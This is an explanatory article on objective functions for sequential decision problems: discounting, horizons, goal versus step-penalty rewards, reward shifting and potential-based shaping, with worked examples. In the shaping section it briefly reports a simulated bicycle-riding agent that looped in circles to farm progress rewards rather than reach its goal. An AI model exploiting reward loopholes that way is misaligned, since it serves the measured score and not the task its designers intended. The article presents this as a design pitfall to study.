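# How objective functions for sequential decision problems are built, and how the choice decides which policy is optimal

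## How an objective function is built, stage by stage

In a sequential decision problem, an agent (a person, firm or machine) acts repeatedly, and each action affects both the immediate result and what later actions can achieve. Examples include a shop restocking its shelves every night, a baseball pitcher choosing the next throw, and a robot finding its way through an office. Operations research, economics, control theory and artificial intelligence all study such problems, mostly using the same mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP).

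Solving a sequential decision problem means finding a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that no other policy beats. An objective function provides the standard for comparing policies. It takes all the courses that events might follow under a policy, together with their probabilities, and returns a single number. The optimal policy is the one with the best number. Two people who agree on every fact about a problem can therefore disagree about which policy is optimal because they use different objective functions. In his Brown University doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Sequential Decision Making*, Littman (1996) called the choice of objective function "a critical part of the statement of the problem to be solved" and sorted the common choices into a scheme of five stages.

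### States, actions, policies and sequences

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) illustrates the MDP with an office robot that fetches mail and coffee. A state describes the system at one moment, such as where the robot is, whether mail is waiting, and whether the robot is carrying any. Five locations and two yes-or-no facts make 20 states. An action is something the robot can do, such as moving to the next room or picking up the mail. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A move might succeed 90% of the time and leave the robot where it was the other 10%. The reward R(s, a) is a number attached to taking action a in state s. A negative reward is a cost.

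"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the modeller can add to the state anything from the past that affects the future, though this makes the set of states larger. Boutilier and colleagues make the same point about rewards. A reward cannot express a rule such as "do not let mail sit for more than ten minutes" if it depends only on the robot's position and the mailbox, but it can if the state also includes how long the mail has been waiting.

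Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, classify policies by whether they use the whole history or only the current state, and by whether they specify an action or draw one at random. The most general policies use the history and may choose at random. The simplest are stationary, meaning that they prescribe the same action whenever the same state comes up. Storing a history-dependent policy takes space that grows exponentially with the length of the problem, but such a policy is usually unnecessary. With a finite horizon, some optimal policy depends only on the state and the time. With an infinite horizon, some optimal policy is stationary under several common criteria.

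Fix a policy and a starting state, and the probability of every possible sequence q of states and actions follows by multiplication:

Pr(q) = π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. Suppose the robot is two rooms from the office and always tries to move closer. It arrives in exactly two steps with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, in exactly three with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.162, and so on. For purposes of evaluation, then, a policy is a lottery over sequences, and an objective function puts a price on the lottery.

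Writers differ on whether the objective is part of the model. Littman includes the discount factor (a number γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a value once for each step of delay) in the formal definition of an MDP, along with the states and actions. Puterman and Chan include the planning horizon in the model but treat the criterion for comparing policies as a separate choice.

### Value functions and the one-step recursion

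A value function gives the worth of a policy from each possible starting state. Computing it by listing sequences is hopeless for all but the shortest problems, since the number of sequences explodes with the horizon. The standard way round is a recursion. For a stationary policy π and a discounted sum of rewards,

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′),

with the sum running over all next states s′. In words, the value of a state is what the next step yields plus γ times the expected value of wherever that step leads. There is one linear equation per state, and for γ below 1 the equations have exactly one solution.

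Suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the office, with no discounting. From one room away, V₁ = −1 + 0.1 · V₁ + 0.9 · 0, which gives V₁ = −1.11. From two rooms away, V₂ = −1 + 0.1 · V₂ + 0.9 · V₁, which gives V₂ = −2.22. The trip from two rooms away therefore takes 2.22 steps on average, and we can calculate this without summing the infinite series of arrival times (2 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.162 + …).

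Finding the best policy takes one change to the equation: replace the policy's action by whichever action makes the right-hand side largest.

V\*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V\*(s′) ]

For discounted problems with an infinite horizon, Littman credits Ronald Howard with the proof that one stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. Any policy that takes a maximising action in each state is optimal in this way. With a finite horizon, the same idea works backwards from the end, with the value at k steps left depending on the value at k − 1 steps left. The best action in a given state can change as the end approaches.

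All of this relies on a discounted sum splitting into its first term and γ times another discounted sum of the same kind. Other objectives don't always split this way. In a long-run average, for instance, the first reward has no weight, so a different kind of equation has to replace the recursion.

### The five stages

Littman starts with the set of all possible sequences, rather than a recursion, and reduces it to one number in stages, each with three options.

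| Stage | Option | Definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transition values | reward | rₜ = reward for action aₜ in state sₜ |
| | steps | rₜ = −1 |
| | goals | rₜ = +1 if sₜ₊₁ is a goal, otherwise 0 |
| Horizon truncation | finite | k = a fixed number of steps |
| | infinite | k = ∞ |
| | goal | k = T, the number of steps until the first entry into a goal |
| Sequence summary | discounted | v(q) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ |
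| | undiscounted | v(q) = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₖ₋₁ |
| | average | v(q) = (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₖ₋₁) / k, as a limit if k = ∞ |
| Value summary | expected | Σ v(q) · Pr(q) over all sequences |
| | worst case | smallest v(q) |
| | best case | largest v(q) |
| Other agents | none | no further step |
| | cooperative | the others act so as to maximise the value |
| | competitive | the others act so as to minimise it |

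Each stage can reverse a ranking on its own. Littman illustrates the scheme with three sequences whose transition values begin as follows:

- +0.2, +0.1, −9.0, 0.0, +7.1
- +2.8, +4.0, +4.8, +2.9, +7.4
- +3.3, −3.7, +5.0, +6.2, 0.0

He attaches no probabilities to the sequences, so we can assume that a policy produces the one with the −9.0 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. We can compare it with a policy that earns 0 at every step.

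The environment is the same in all of the following comparisons. If the sequences are cut off after three steps, the plain sums are −8.7, +11.6 and +4.6. Their expectation is −0.30, so the dull policy is better. If they are cut off after five steps, the bad sequence has recovered most of its loss, so the expectation rises to about +7.4 and the risky policy is better. With three steps and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the −9.0 arrives late enough for discounting to reduce its weight. The expectation becomes +0.08, which makes the risky policy slightly better. Under a worst-case summary, the dull policy is better at either length.

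The last stage differs from the earlier ones because it adds other agents, whose actions can change the probability of each sequence but not its value. A policy therefore has no single expected value until we specify how the other agents behave. In the cooperative case, we assume they act as helpfully as possible, and in the competitive case, as harmfully as possible.

Over an infinite horizon, every individual sequence may have probability zero. In that case, the sum used for the expected value in the table stands for an integral over sequences.

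### Where the sums begin and end

Published formulas in this literature often have an off-by-one error in their last term. Littman sums from t = 0 to t = k, giving k + 1 terms for a k-step horizon, and his average divides a sum of l + 1 terms by l. The error vanishes in the limit for an infinite-horizon average, but it can change the answer when the horizon is short.

*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026), which studies decision problems where an adversary sets the transition probabilities within given bounds, uses a cleaner convention. It numbers steps from 0, and a horizon of N steps covers the N values before time N. The table above uses the same numbering, so a horizon of k steps covers r₀ to rₖ₋₁. When a goal ends the sequence, the last value counted is the one for the transition into the goal, so a sequence that takes T steps to arrive has T terms.

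Rewarding states rather than transitions raises its own version of the problem, since a history with five actions passes through six states. Boutilier and colleagues describe one such history, in which mail arrives and a robot picks it up and delivers it. The robot earns 10 in the first state and 10 in the last, loses 1 for each of four actions, and stays put once without penalty, for a total of 16. They then give the discounted contribution at γ = 0.9 as 12.2, but this includes a penalty for a sixth action that is not counted in the 16. The discounted total for the same five actions is 12.8.

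### Two hundred forty-three combinations

Three options at each of five stages give 3⁵ = 243 objective functions. Littman identifies nine that had attracted attention by 1996, which fit his scheme as follows.

| Objective | Transition value | Truncation | Sequence summary | Value summary | Other agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected discounted reward | reward | infinite | discounted | expected | none |
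| Minimax expected discounted reward | reward | infinite | discounted | expected | competitive |
| Worst-case discounted reward | reward | infinite | discounted | worst case | none |
| Expected average reward | reward | infinite | average | expected | none |
| Minimax expected average reward | reward | infinite | average | expected | competitive |
| Expected reward until goal ("cost-to-go") | reward | goal | undiscounted | expected | none |
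| Goal probability | goals | goal | undiscounted | expected | none |
| Minimax goal probability | goals | goal | undiscounted | expected | competitive |
| Multi-agent expected discounted reward | reward | infinite | discounted | expected | cooperative |

"Minimax" means that the policy maximises the lowest value its opponents can force. The original entry for the last row gives no horizon, so the one shown is the natural reading. Goal probability is also an expected sum. If each sequence scores 1 on entering a goal and then stops, its total is 1 or 0, and the expected total is the probability of ever reaching a goal.

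Eight of the nine objectives on the list take an expectation, none takes the best case, and none has a fixed horizon. Littman uses expected discounted reward over an infinite horizon for his own algorithms, whether the agent acts alone or against an opponent, because its mathematical properties make it easy to work with. He also makes the much stronger claim that it contains all the other objectives as special cases.

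An objective function also does not have to be maximised. Littman cites work by Nicholas Kushmerick, Steve Hanks and Daniel Weld for the goal-probability entry, and Boutilier and colleagues describe the same work as a search for any plan whose chance of success exceeds a threshold. Both descriptions assign the same number to each plan, but they differ on whether a plan with a 96% chance of success is better than one with a 95% chance when both exceed the threshold.

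Littman remarks that all 243 combinations appear to be meaningful. This is not quite right. Give every transition the value −1 and let the horizon be fixed or infinite. Every sequence now has the same summary: −k or −∞ for the plain sum, −(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) or −1/(1 − γ) for the discounted sum, and −1 for the average. No policy can do better or worse than any other, and neither a helper nor an opponent can make a difference. One transition value, two truncations, three sequence summaries, three value summaries and three settings for other agents multiply to 54 empty combinations. (The count is plain arithmetic on his scheme, not a figure from the thesis.)

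"Take as few steps as possible" is an objective only if the sequence can stop, for example on reaching the goal, and the −1s are summed. Their average is −1 no matter when the sequence stops, so nine more combinations are empty, for a total of 63.

Of the 180 that remain, 18 duplicate others, because the average over a fixed horizon is the plain sum divided by k, and dividing every policy's value by the same constant doesn't change the ranking. The 18 are the averages of rewards and of goal indicators under each of the nine pairings of value summary and other agents.

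Some of the other objectives are meaningful only in certain environments. With undiscounted reward over an infinite horizon, a policy that earns 1 per step forever and one that earns 2 both have infinite value, so the objective ranks them equally. If rewards alternate between +1 and −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0, so the objective is undefined. Latha and colleagues avoid this second problem by allowing only non-negative rewards when they use this objective. Boutilier and colleagues describe another safe case, in which the agent is certain to reach a goal and all rewards after that are zero. The running average of rewards can also fail to converge, so Latha and colleagues define their average-reward objective by its lower limit, which is the lowest level that the average keeps returning to or approaching however long one waits. This limit exists for every sequence.

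None of this weakens the scheme much, because Littman meant it as a vocabulary for the objectives in his later chapters and said that it did not cover the whole range. Thirty years later, his table can still express all four objectives that Latha and colleagues use: total reward up to a fixed time, total reward without end, discounted sum and long-run average. Their fifth stage is the competitive one, in which the agent picks a strategy to maximise the value and the adversary picks transition probabilities to minimise it. They go beyond Littman in the value summary, where they use three measures of risk alongside the expectation.

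The choice of objective can determine whether a problem is solvable by computer. Suppose an agent sees only part of the state, and we want to know whether it can guarantee a value above a given threshold. An algorithm can always answer this for total reward over a finite horizon, though perhaps very slowly. No algorithm can answer it in every case for total reward over an infinite horizon or for the long-run average.

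### One choice, three answers

*Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996), a survey of how agents can learn by trial and error, gives a small example in which the three main kinds of objective lead to different choices. The agent chooses once among three branches, and nothing that follows is random. The first branch gives no reward for 2 steps and then +2 at every step forever. The second gives no reward for 5 steps and then +10 at every step, and the third gives no reward for 6 steps and then +11 at every step.

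| Objective | First branch (+2) | Second branch (+10) | Third branch (+11) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum over 5 steps | **6** | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 16.2 | **59.0** | 58.5 |
| Long-run average | 2 | 10 | **11** |

Over five steps, only the first branch yields any reward, 2 on each of three steps. By the formula for a geometric series, a reward of c per step that begins after d steps has a discounted sum of c · γᵈ / (1 − γ), so the second branch gives 10 × 0.59049 / 0.1 = 59.0. The long-run average doesn't depend on the wait, so it is highest for the branch with the highest eventual reward per step.

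The parameters matter as much as the kind of objective. With discounting, the second branch overtakes the first when 10γ⁵ > 2γ², which simplifies to γ³ > 0.2, or γ above about 0.585. The third overtakes the second when 11γ⁶ > 10γ⁵, or γ above 10/11 (about 0.909). The example's value of 0.9 is just below this second threshold, so raising γ to 0.91 puts the third branch ahead.

The best branch also depends on the length of a fixed horizon. For k ≥ 6, the three branches' totals after k steps are 2(k − 2), 10(k − 5) and 11(k − 6). The first branch is best for horizons of 3 to 5 steps, and the second for 6 to 15. The second and third tie at 110 for a horizon of 16 steps, and the third is best for longer horizons. With a long enough horizon, or a discount factor close enough to 1, the third branch is optimal under all three kinds of objective.

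Because the optimal branch switches at 6 steps, an off-by-one error in the horizon can change which branch is optimal. Kaelbling and colleagues give the short horizon as h = 5 in their text and h = 4 in their figure, and their formula adds the rewards from t = 0 to t = h. Their totals of 6, 0 and 0 require exactly five rewards, which matches the figure's h = 4. With h = 5, the formula adds six rewards, the totals become 8, 10 and 0, and the second branch is optimal instead of the first.

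They also make two claims about other parameters, one of which is wrong. They correctly say that the first branch is best with γ = 0.2, where its discounted sum is 0.1, against 0.004 for the second and less than 0.001 for the third. But they are wrong that the second branch is best with h = 1000. Over 1000 steps the second branch earns 10 × 995 = 9,950 and the third earns 11 × 994 = 10,934, a gap too large for one extra term in the sum to close. The second branch is strictly best only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps.

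## What a single step is worth: rewards, step counts and goal indicators

The three branches in the last example used the same rewards and differed only in the horizon and the way of summing. The rewards are also a choice, and Littman's scheme begins there, with free-form rewards, step counts or goal indicators. In *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, a thesis on robot planning, Koenig (1997) calls a reward of −1 per step "action-penalty" and a reward of +1 for entering a goal "goal-reward". Whether each one actually expresses "reach the goal quickly" depends on discounting and on how random the environment is.

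### What each kind of value can express

Free-form rewards can express degrees of success. Suppose a robot can leave a parcel on the recipient's desk or at the front door. Rewards of 10 and 6 record that the desk is better and also by how much. We can then compare a policy that reaches the desk 70% of the time and otherwise fails (7 on average) with one that always reaches the door (6). A goal indicator has to count both places as success or count the door as failure. The price of the extra detail is that somebody has to pick the numbers, and the optimal policy depends on their ratios. If the door were worth 8, the safe policy would win. (The axioms that would justify such numbers belong to the case for discounting.)

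Step counts need no such judgement, because once the modeller has named the goal, the only remaining question is how soon the agent gets there. Koenig adds that step penalties extend easily to actions that take different amounts of time, and that without discounting all the values are integers, which a computer can store exactly and in less memory.

Goal indicators require the least of the modeller, who only has to list the states in which the task is done. The modeller doesn't need to know how long the task should take or how much a minute's delay matters. But anything missing from the list has no effect on how a plan is scored. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, give the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to walk past certain landmarks. A planner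 whose model includes the metro sends the tourist underground, which satisfies the stated goal but misses the landmarks. They propose working out which places the user probably thought unavoidable, and asking the user about those that the planner cannot include.

### What the two codings measure

As before, the sequence stops after T steps, when the agent first enters a goal, and T is infinite if it never does. Assume the agent doesn't start in a goal. Under the goal indicator, the rewards in a successful sequence are T − 1 zeros followed by a 1, so their discounted sum is γ^(T−1). Under the step count, the sum is −(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)), which equals −(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). A sequence that never reaches a goal has a discounted sum of 0 under the goal indicator and −1/(1 − γ) under the step count. Both formulas cover this case if we read γ^T as 0. The value of a policy is the expected discounted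 sum.

| Transition value | Undiscounted | Discounted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +1 for entering a goal | P(T finite) | E[γ^(T−1)] |
| −1 for every step | −E[T] | −(1 − E[γ^T]) / (1 − γ) |

Without discounting, the goal indicator gives the probability of ever arriving, and the step count gives the expected time to arrive. The goal indicator therefore assigns the same value to arriving tomorrow and arriving in a century. The expected time is infinite if there is any chance of never arriving, so the step count cannot distinguish a policy that fails one time in a hundred from one that fails every time.

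Still, the two codings never rank two policies in opposite orders. They differ only when one coding ties the policies and the other does not. If one policy has a higher probability of arriving than a second, the second must sometimes fail to arrive, so its expected time is infinite and the step count cannot rank it higher.

With discounting, both values depend on the policy only through E[γ^T], and both increase with it. They therefore rank all policies identically, whatever the environment. Combining them doesn't help either. If we charge 1 per step and also pay a bonus R for entering the goal, the discounted sum is

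Rγ^(T−1) − (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) = γ^T · [R/γ + 1/(1 − γ)] − 1/(1 − γ),

which again increases with γ^T for any positive R. A modeller who spends an afternoon tuning the goal bonus against the step penalty is not changing the optimal policy at all, provided that every goal earns the same bonus.

E[γ^T] differs from both the probability of arriving and the expected time. Koenig shows that maximising it is the same as maximising the expected utility of the step count under an exponential utility function. This function is convex, so a gamble scores higher than a certain step count with the same average. For example, a certain 10 steps and an even chance of 1 or 19 steps have the same average, but at γ = 0.9 the certain route scores 0.39 under the goal indicator and the gamble scores 0.58. In an environment without chance, the shortest path is best under both the discounted goal indicator and the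 plain step count.

In Koenig's example, an agent has five coloured blocks and must build a stack of three in the order black, white, black. Painting a block takes three minutes and always works. Moving one onto another takes a minute and works only 10% of the time. One plan paints two blocks and always takes six minutes. Another could finish in three minutes with luck but averages 21. If his results are converted into a discount factor per minute, γ, the six-minute plan is best when γ is above about 0.39, the plan that averages 21 minutes is best when γ is below about 0.01, and a different plan is best in between. Ordinary values of γ are well above 0.39, so in this task they select the sensible six-minute plan. They are less reliable in a task with dead ends.

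### Two routes to a goal

Route A reaches the goal in 1 step with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a dead end, a state from which no goal can be reached. Route B always reaches the goal in 10 steps.

| Objective | Route A | Route B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal indicator, undiscounted | 0.9 | **1** |
| Step count, undiscounted | −∞ | **−10** |
| Goal indicator, γ = 0.95 | **0.9** | 0.63 |
| Step count, γ = 0.95 | **−2.9** | −8.0 |
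| Goal indicator, γ = 0.99 | 0.9 | **0.914** |
| Step count, γ = 0.99 | −10.9 | **−9.6** |

Without discounting, B is optimal under both codings. With discounting, A's goal-indicator value is 0.9 and B's is γ⁹, so A is better when γ⁹ < 0.9, or when γ is below about 0.988. Under the step count, the optimal choice switches at the same γ, because discounting limits the total penalty for never arriving to 1/(1 − γ) steps' worth, which is 20 at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.95, saving nine steps outweighs a one-in-ten chance of losing 20. A modeller who regards the dead end as a catastrophe has to express that some other way, and planners have special methods for such problems.

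Tulli and colleagues use a goal indicator with γ below 1 and describe a policy's value as directly proportional to its probability of reaching the goal, which is exactly true only without discounting. At γ = 0.95, route A has 43% more value than route B but a lower probability of success. The error doesn't affect their test for whether the agent can avoid a given state on the way to the goal. The test puts a large penalty on that state, removes chance from the model, and checks only whether the best achievable value is above zero, which discounting cannot change.

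### Shifting and scaling the numbers

Multiplying every transition value by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, so the ranking stays the same. A step penalty of −5 therefore ranks policies the same way as −1 if there is nothing else in the sum. But doubling the reward for the desk without doubling the one for the door can change the ranking.

Adding a constant c to every transition value is harmless as long as all sequences have the same length. Over a fixed horizon of k steps, it adds ck to every plain sum. Over an infinite horizon, it adds c/(1 − γ) to every discounted sum and c to every long-run average. (It can wreck an undiscounted infinite sum by making every total infinite.)

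When sequences stop at the goal, adding the same constant c to every reward adds c·E[T] to the expected plain sum, where T is the number of steps. This amount differs from policy to policy, so the constant can change which policy is optimal. For example, the step count gives a reward of −1 per step. Adding 1 makes every transition worth 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. Adding 2 makes every step outside the goal worth +1, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. Koenig notes more generally that if the agent can repeat a loop with a positive total reward indefinitely, it is optimal to keep looping for an arbitrarily long time before finishing.

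Discounting gives only limited protection. Under the goal indicator with a bonus of c per step, an agent next to the goal gets 1 + c by entering and c/(1 − γ) by staying out forever. Staying out is better when c > (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.053 at γ = 0.95 and about 0.010 at γ = 0.99. A small reward for staying alive can easily exceed these thresholds.

Negative constants cause the opposite problem when goals have different rewards. Suppose one goal earns 10 and takes 8 steps, and another earns 5 and takes 1 step. With undiscounted returns, the agent should choose the goal worth 10. Adding −1 to every step changes the totals to 2 and 4, so the agent chooses the nearer goal instead.

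In each case the problem arises because the agent stops. An agent that has stopped in effect earns 0 per step forever, so adding c to the reward for every earlier step changes those rewards relative to that 0. If the agent also received c at every step after reaching the goal, the discounted ranking of policies would stay the same.

These rules also matter to anyone inferring rewards from behaviour. If a change to the rewards does not affect the optimal policy, observing that policy cannot reveal whether the change was made. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues which objects, such as the optimal policy, stay the same under which changes to the rewards, and uses this to judge whether the ambiguity in a data source matters for a given use.

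### Potential-based shaping

Modellers often want to add rewards that are not constant, such as rewards for progress, because a learner that receives nothing until it reaches a distant goal has little to guide it. This is called reward shaping, and it can go badly wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a bicycle with four positions in a row before the goal. Every move between positions has a reward of −1, and the last move, into the goal, has a reward of 100. Suppose the modeller adds a bonus of 3 for each move forward from one position to the next. Riding one position forward then gives 2 and riding back gives −1, so each round trip gives a net reward of 1. Without discounting, repeating the round trip forever is worth more than any finite reward for reaching the goal.

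This has happened in practice. Klassen quotes a 1998 report by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who rewarded a learning agent for driving a simulated bicycle towards a goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. To the reward for moving from s to s′, add

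F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They proved that a policy is optimal for the shaped problem if and only if it is optimal for the original one. In the bicycle example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions give the same +3 for going forward but also −3 for going back. A round trip then has a total reward of −2, the same as with no bonus.

The theorem holds because the bonuses cancel along any sequence. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it enters, and the next step subtracts the same amount on leaving. For a sequence that visits s₀, s₁, … and stops at s_N, Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the sum and gets

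shaped total = original total + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1, the potentials are bounded and the process never stops, the middle term vanishes. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent starts. Since it shifts the return of every sequence from a given start by the same amount, the ranking is unchanged whether returns are summarized by their expectation, worst case or best case.

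Klassen presents the proof using the one-step recursion. Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of its optimality equation gives the optimality equation of the shaped problem, so the shaped values are Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). Because the same number is subtracted for every action in a state, the best action there does not change. The same identity holds for every policy, so shaping also preserves the amount by which each policy falls short of optimal.

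Episodes that stop at the goal need more care. For γ = 1, the theorem as Klassen presents it assumes that every policy reaches a single terminal state with probability 1, and the identity between the two sets of values requires Φ = 0 there. His bicycle example has a potential of 9 at the goal, but this is harmless. Only differences in potential matter without discounting, so we can subtract 9 from every state's potential.

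With several terminal states, subtracting a constant may not be enough. Grześ gives a counterexample in which an agent chooses between two of them. Entering the first earns 0 and entering the second earns 100. The potential is 1,000 at the first, 10 at the second and 0 at the state before them. The shaped rewards are therefore 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first state, which is worse, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10.

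He had earlier proposed to fix this by giving no shaping reward on the last transition. That doesn't work, because the same imbalance can arise one step earlier. Setting Φ to zero at whatever state a sequence ends in does work, and this includes a state where a time limit cuts the sequence off. The original potential can still apply at that state when another sequence passes through it without ending.

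The counterexample does not apply to the infinite-horizon theorem because an agent that stays in the terminal state receives (γ − 1)Φ at every step. These rewards have a discounted sum of exactly −Φ, which cancels the potential the agent collected on entering. If the sequence stops at the terminal state, the agent never receives them and the potential is not cancelled.

Scaling and shaping together also explain why the discounted goal indicator and step count agree. Multiplying the goal indicator by γ/(1 − γ), then adding shaping with Φ = 1/(1 − γ) in every ordinary state and Φ = 0 in the goal, gives the step count. The reward for a step between ordinary states becomes (γ − 1)/(1 − γ) = −1, and the reward for the step into the goal becomes γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ), which is also −1.

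The theorem lets the modeller choose Φ, and some choices are much more useful than others. If Φ equals the optimal value function, every state has an optimal value of 0 after shaping, so there is very little left to learn. The modeller doesn't know that function in advance, but an estimate may be good enough. In the grid experiments that Klassen describes, a move goes the intended way 80% of the time and at random otherwise. An agent heading for the goal therefore gets about 0.8 squares closer per step, so the potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a version where the agent must collect numbered flags in order, the potential estimates the remaining time from the number of flags left.

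### Same optimum, different difficulty

The choice between two codings with the same optimal policy can matter enormously for an agent that has to find the goal by trial and error, though it mostly doesn't matter for a planner that knows the transition probabilities and solves the problem exactly. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) is the classic analysis. It is old and covers a very simple learner, but the mechanism it describes is clear.

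The learner uses Q-learning. It stores an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state, always takes the action with the highest estimate, and breaks ties at random. In an environment without chance, it updates the estimate after each move to

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. It has no map and no information about where the goal is. The question is how many actions it takes before it reaches a goal for the first time.

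Suppose all estimates start at 0 and rewards are coded with the goal indicator. Every move before the first success earns 0 and leads to a state whose estimates are all 0, so no estimate changes. The estimates therefore don't record which actions the learner has tried, and it moves at random. Steven Whitehead showed in 1991 that the expected number of actions before the first success can then be exponential in the number of states, n. This was puzzling at the time because other researchers were reporting good results with similar learners.

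If each step instead gives a reward of −1, the estimate for an action drops to −1 the first time the learner tries it, and untried actions in the same state look better. According to Koenig's thesis, the number of actions before the first success is then at most proportional to n³, with or without discounting, in any deterministic environment where the goal always remains reachable.

Koenig and Simmons show in *Exploration with and without a Map* that no learner starting without information can have a better worst-case order of growth. Their example is a chain of states in which state i has one action leading to state i + 1 and one action back to each earlier state. A learner that happens to try the wrong actions first needs at least (n³ − n)/6 steps, which is 165 for n = 10. The zero-initialised learner with the goal indicator wanders at random through the same ten states and needs about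 703,000 steps on average, by a direct calculation from the chain's transition probabilities.

Koenig shows that the learner with the goal indicator does just as well as the learner with step penalties if its estimates start at 1 or at 1/γ, so that every untried action looks at least as good as immediate success. Starting at 1/γ, it makes the same choices as the learner with step penalties and estimates of 0, as long as both break ties the same way. The difficulty therefore comes from the combination of the coding and the starting estimates.

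This fits a later result by Wiewiora, who proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial estimates come from a potential makes the same updates as one that receives the corresponding shaping rewards. As we saw earlier, the step count is the goal indicator multiplied by γ/(1 − γ) and shaped with a potential of 1/(1 − γ). Dividing that potential by γ/(1 − γ) gives 1/γ, which is Koenig's starting estimate. A step penalty helps this learner explore because it has the same effect as optimistic initial estimates.

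The gap between codings is not always this large. Koenig found that environments in which the agent can undo every move, such as grids and sliding-tile puzzles, are easy even for many methods that are impractical in general. Experiments at the time often used grids, so their encouraging results revealed little about how badly these methods could perform elsewhere. Building a map can also reduce the number of steps. Koenig and Simmons show that in one family of environments, Q-learning can need about n³/16 steps, while a learner that remembers the layout needs at most about 3n²/8.

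The cubic bounds for Q-learning hold only when each action's outcome is deterministic. When outcomes are random, the learner has to try each action many times to estimate its value, and Koenig left that analysis to future work. Goal indicators are still used. Tulli and colleagues chose one in 2025, but their planner starts with a model of the environment, so it doesn't have to find the goal by exploring.

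## The case for a fixed number of steps

Many decisions have a deadline, such as the end of a lease, the end of a sports season, or the last of twelve deliveries under a contract. The natural objective in these cases is the expected sum of rewards over the remaining steps. Kaelbling and colleagues consider this the right model whenever we know how long the agent will operate, as in a system with a hard deadline.

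A sum over k steps is also easy to define, because it needs neither a discount factor to keep it finite nor a proof that a limit exists. In *Finite State and Action MDPs*, a survey of the classical theory, Kallenberg names total expected reward as the usual objective for a finite horizon but finds no unique choice for an infinite one. Even the long-run average has four versions, depending on whether one takes an upper or a lower limit and whether one takes it before or after the expectation. A finite sum can still be discounted if delay matters. Puterman and Chan note that this does not change the theory or the algorithms, though it may change which policy is preferable.

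The modeller still has to choose the number of steps, k, and in the earlier three-branch example k alone determined which branch was best. The case for a fixed horizon is therefore strongest when the problem itself sets k.

### Backward induction

Let Vₜ(s) be the largest expected total that the agent can still earn from state s with t steps left. With no steps left, V₀(s) is whatever the final state is worth. Puterman and Chan call this the terminal reward or scrap value, and it is often 0. For every t from 1 upwards,

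Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₜ₋₁(s′) ].

Backward induction starts at the end, computing V₁ for every state from V₀ and recording the best action in each. It then computes V₂ from V₁, and so on up to Vₖ. Each pass solves a one-decision problem in which the agent collects an immediate reward and then a final reward of Vₜ₋₁(s′) for the state s′ it reaches.

The method relies on Richard Bellman's principle of optimality. According to the lecture notes *Overview of MDP Models*, if an optimal policy reaches a state with positive probability, the rest of the policy must be optimal for the steps that remain from that state. Otherwise we could replace the rest with something better and improve the whole policy. We can replace it because what can happen next depends only on the current state and the time. Doing so improves the total because the rewards already collected add the same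 amount to every continuation.

Backward induction takes far less computation than checking every policy. With 20 states, five actions and ten steps, a policy that depends on the state and the time specifies 200 actions, so there are 5²⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁰, such policies. Backward induction needs about 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000 multiplications per pass and 20,000 in total. Boutilier and colleagues point out that the result also contains an optimal policy for every shorter horizon. The drawback is that the agent must store a separate column of actions for each number of steps left, while a stationary policy needs only one.

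### Why the best action depends on the time left

Suppose an agent in a given state can either take a reward of 1 and stay there, or invest, which earns 0 now and 2 on every later step. The final state adds nothing to the total. The table shows the total reward for each first action if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

| Steps left | Take 1 now | Invest now | Best action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
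| 1 | 1 | 0 | take |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | either |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | invest |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | invest |
| t ≥ 3 | 2t − 3 | 2t − 2 | invest |

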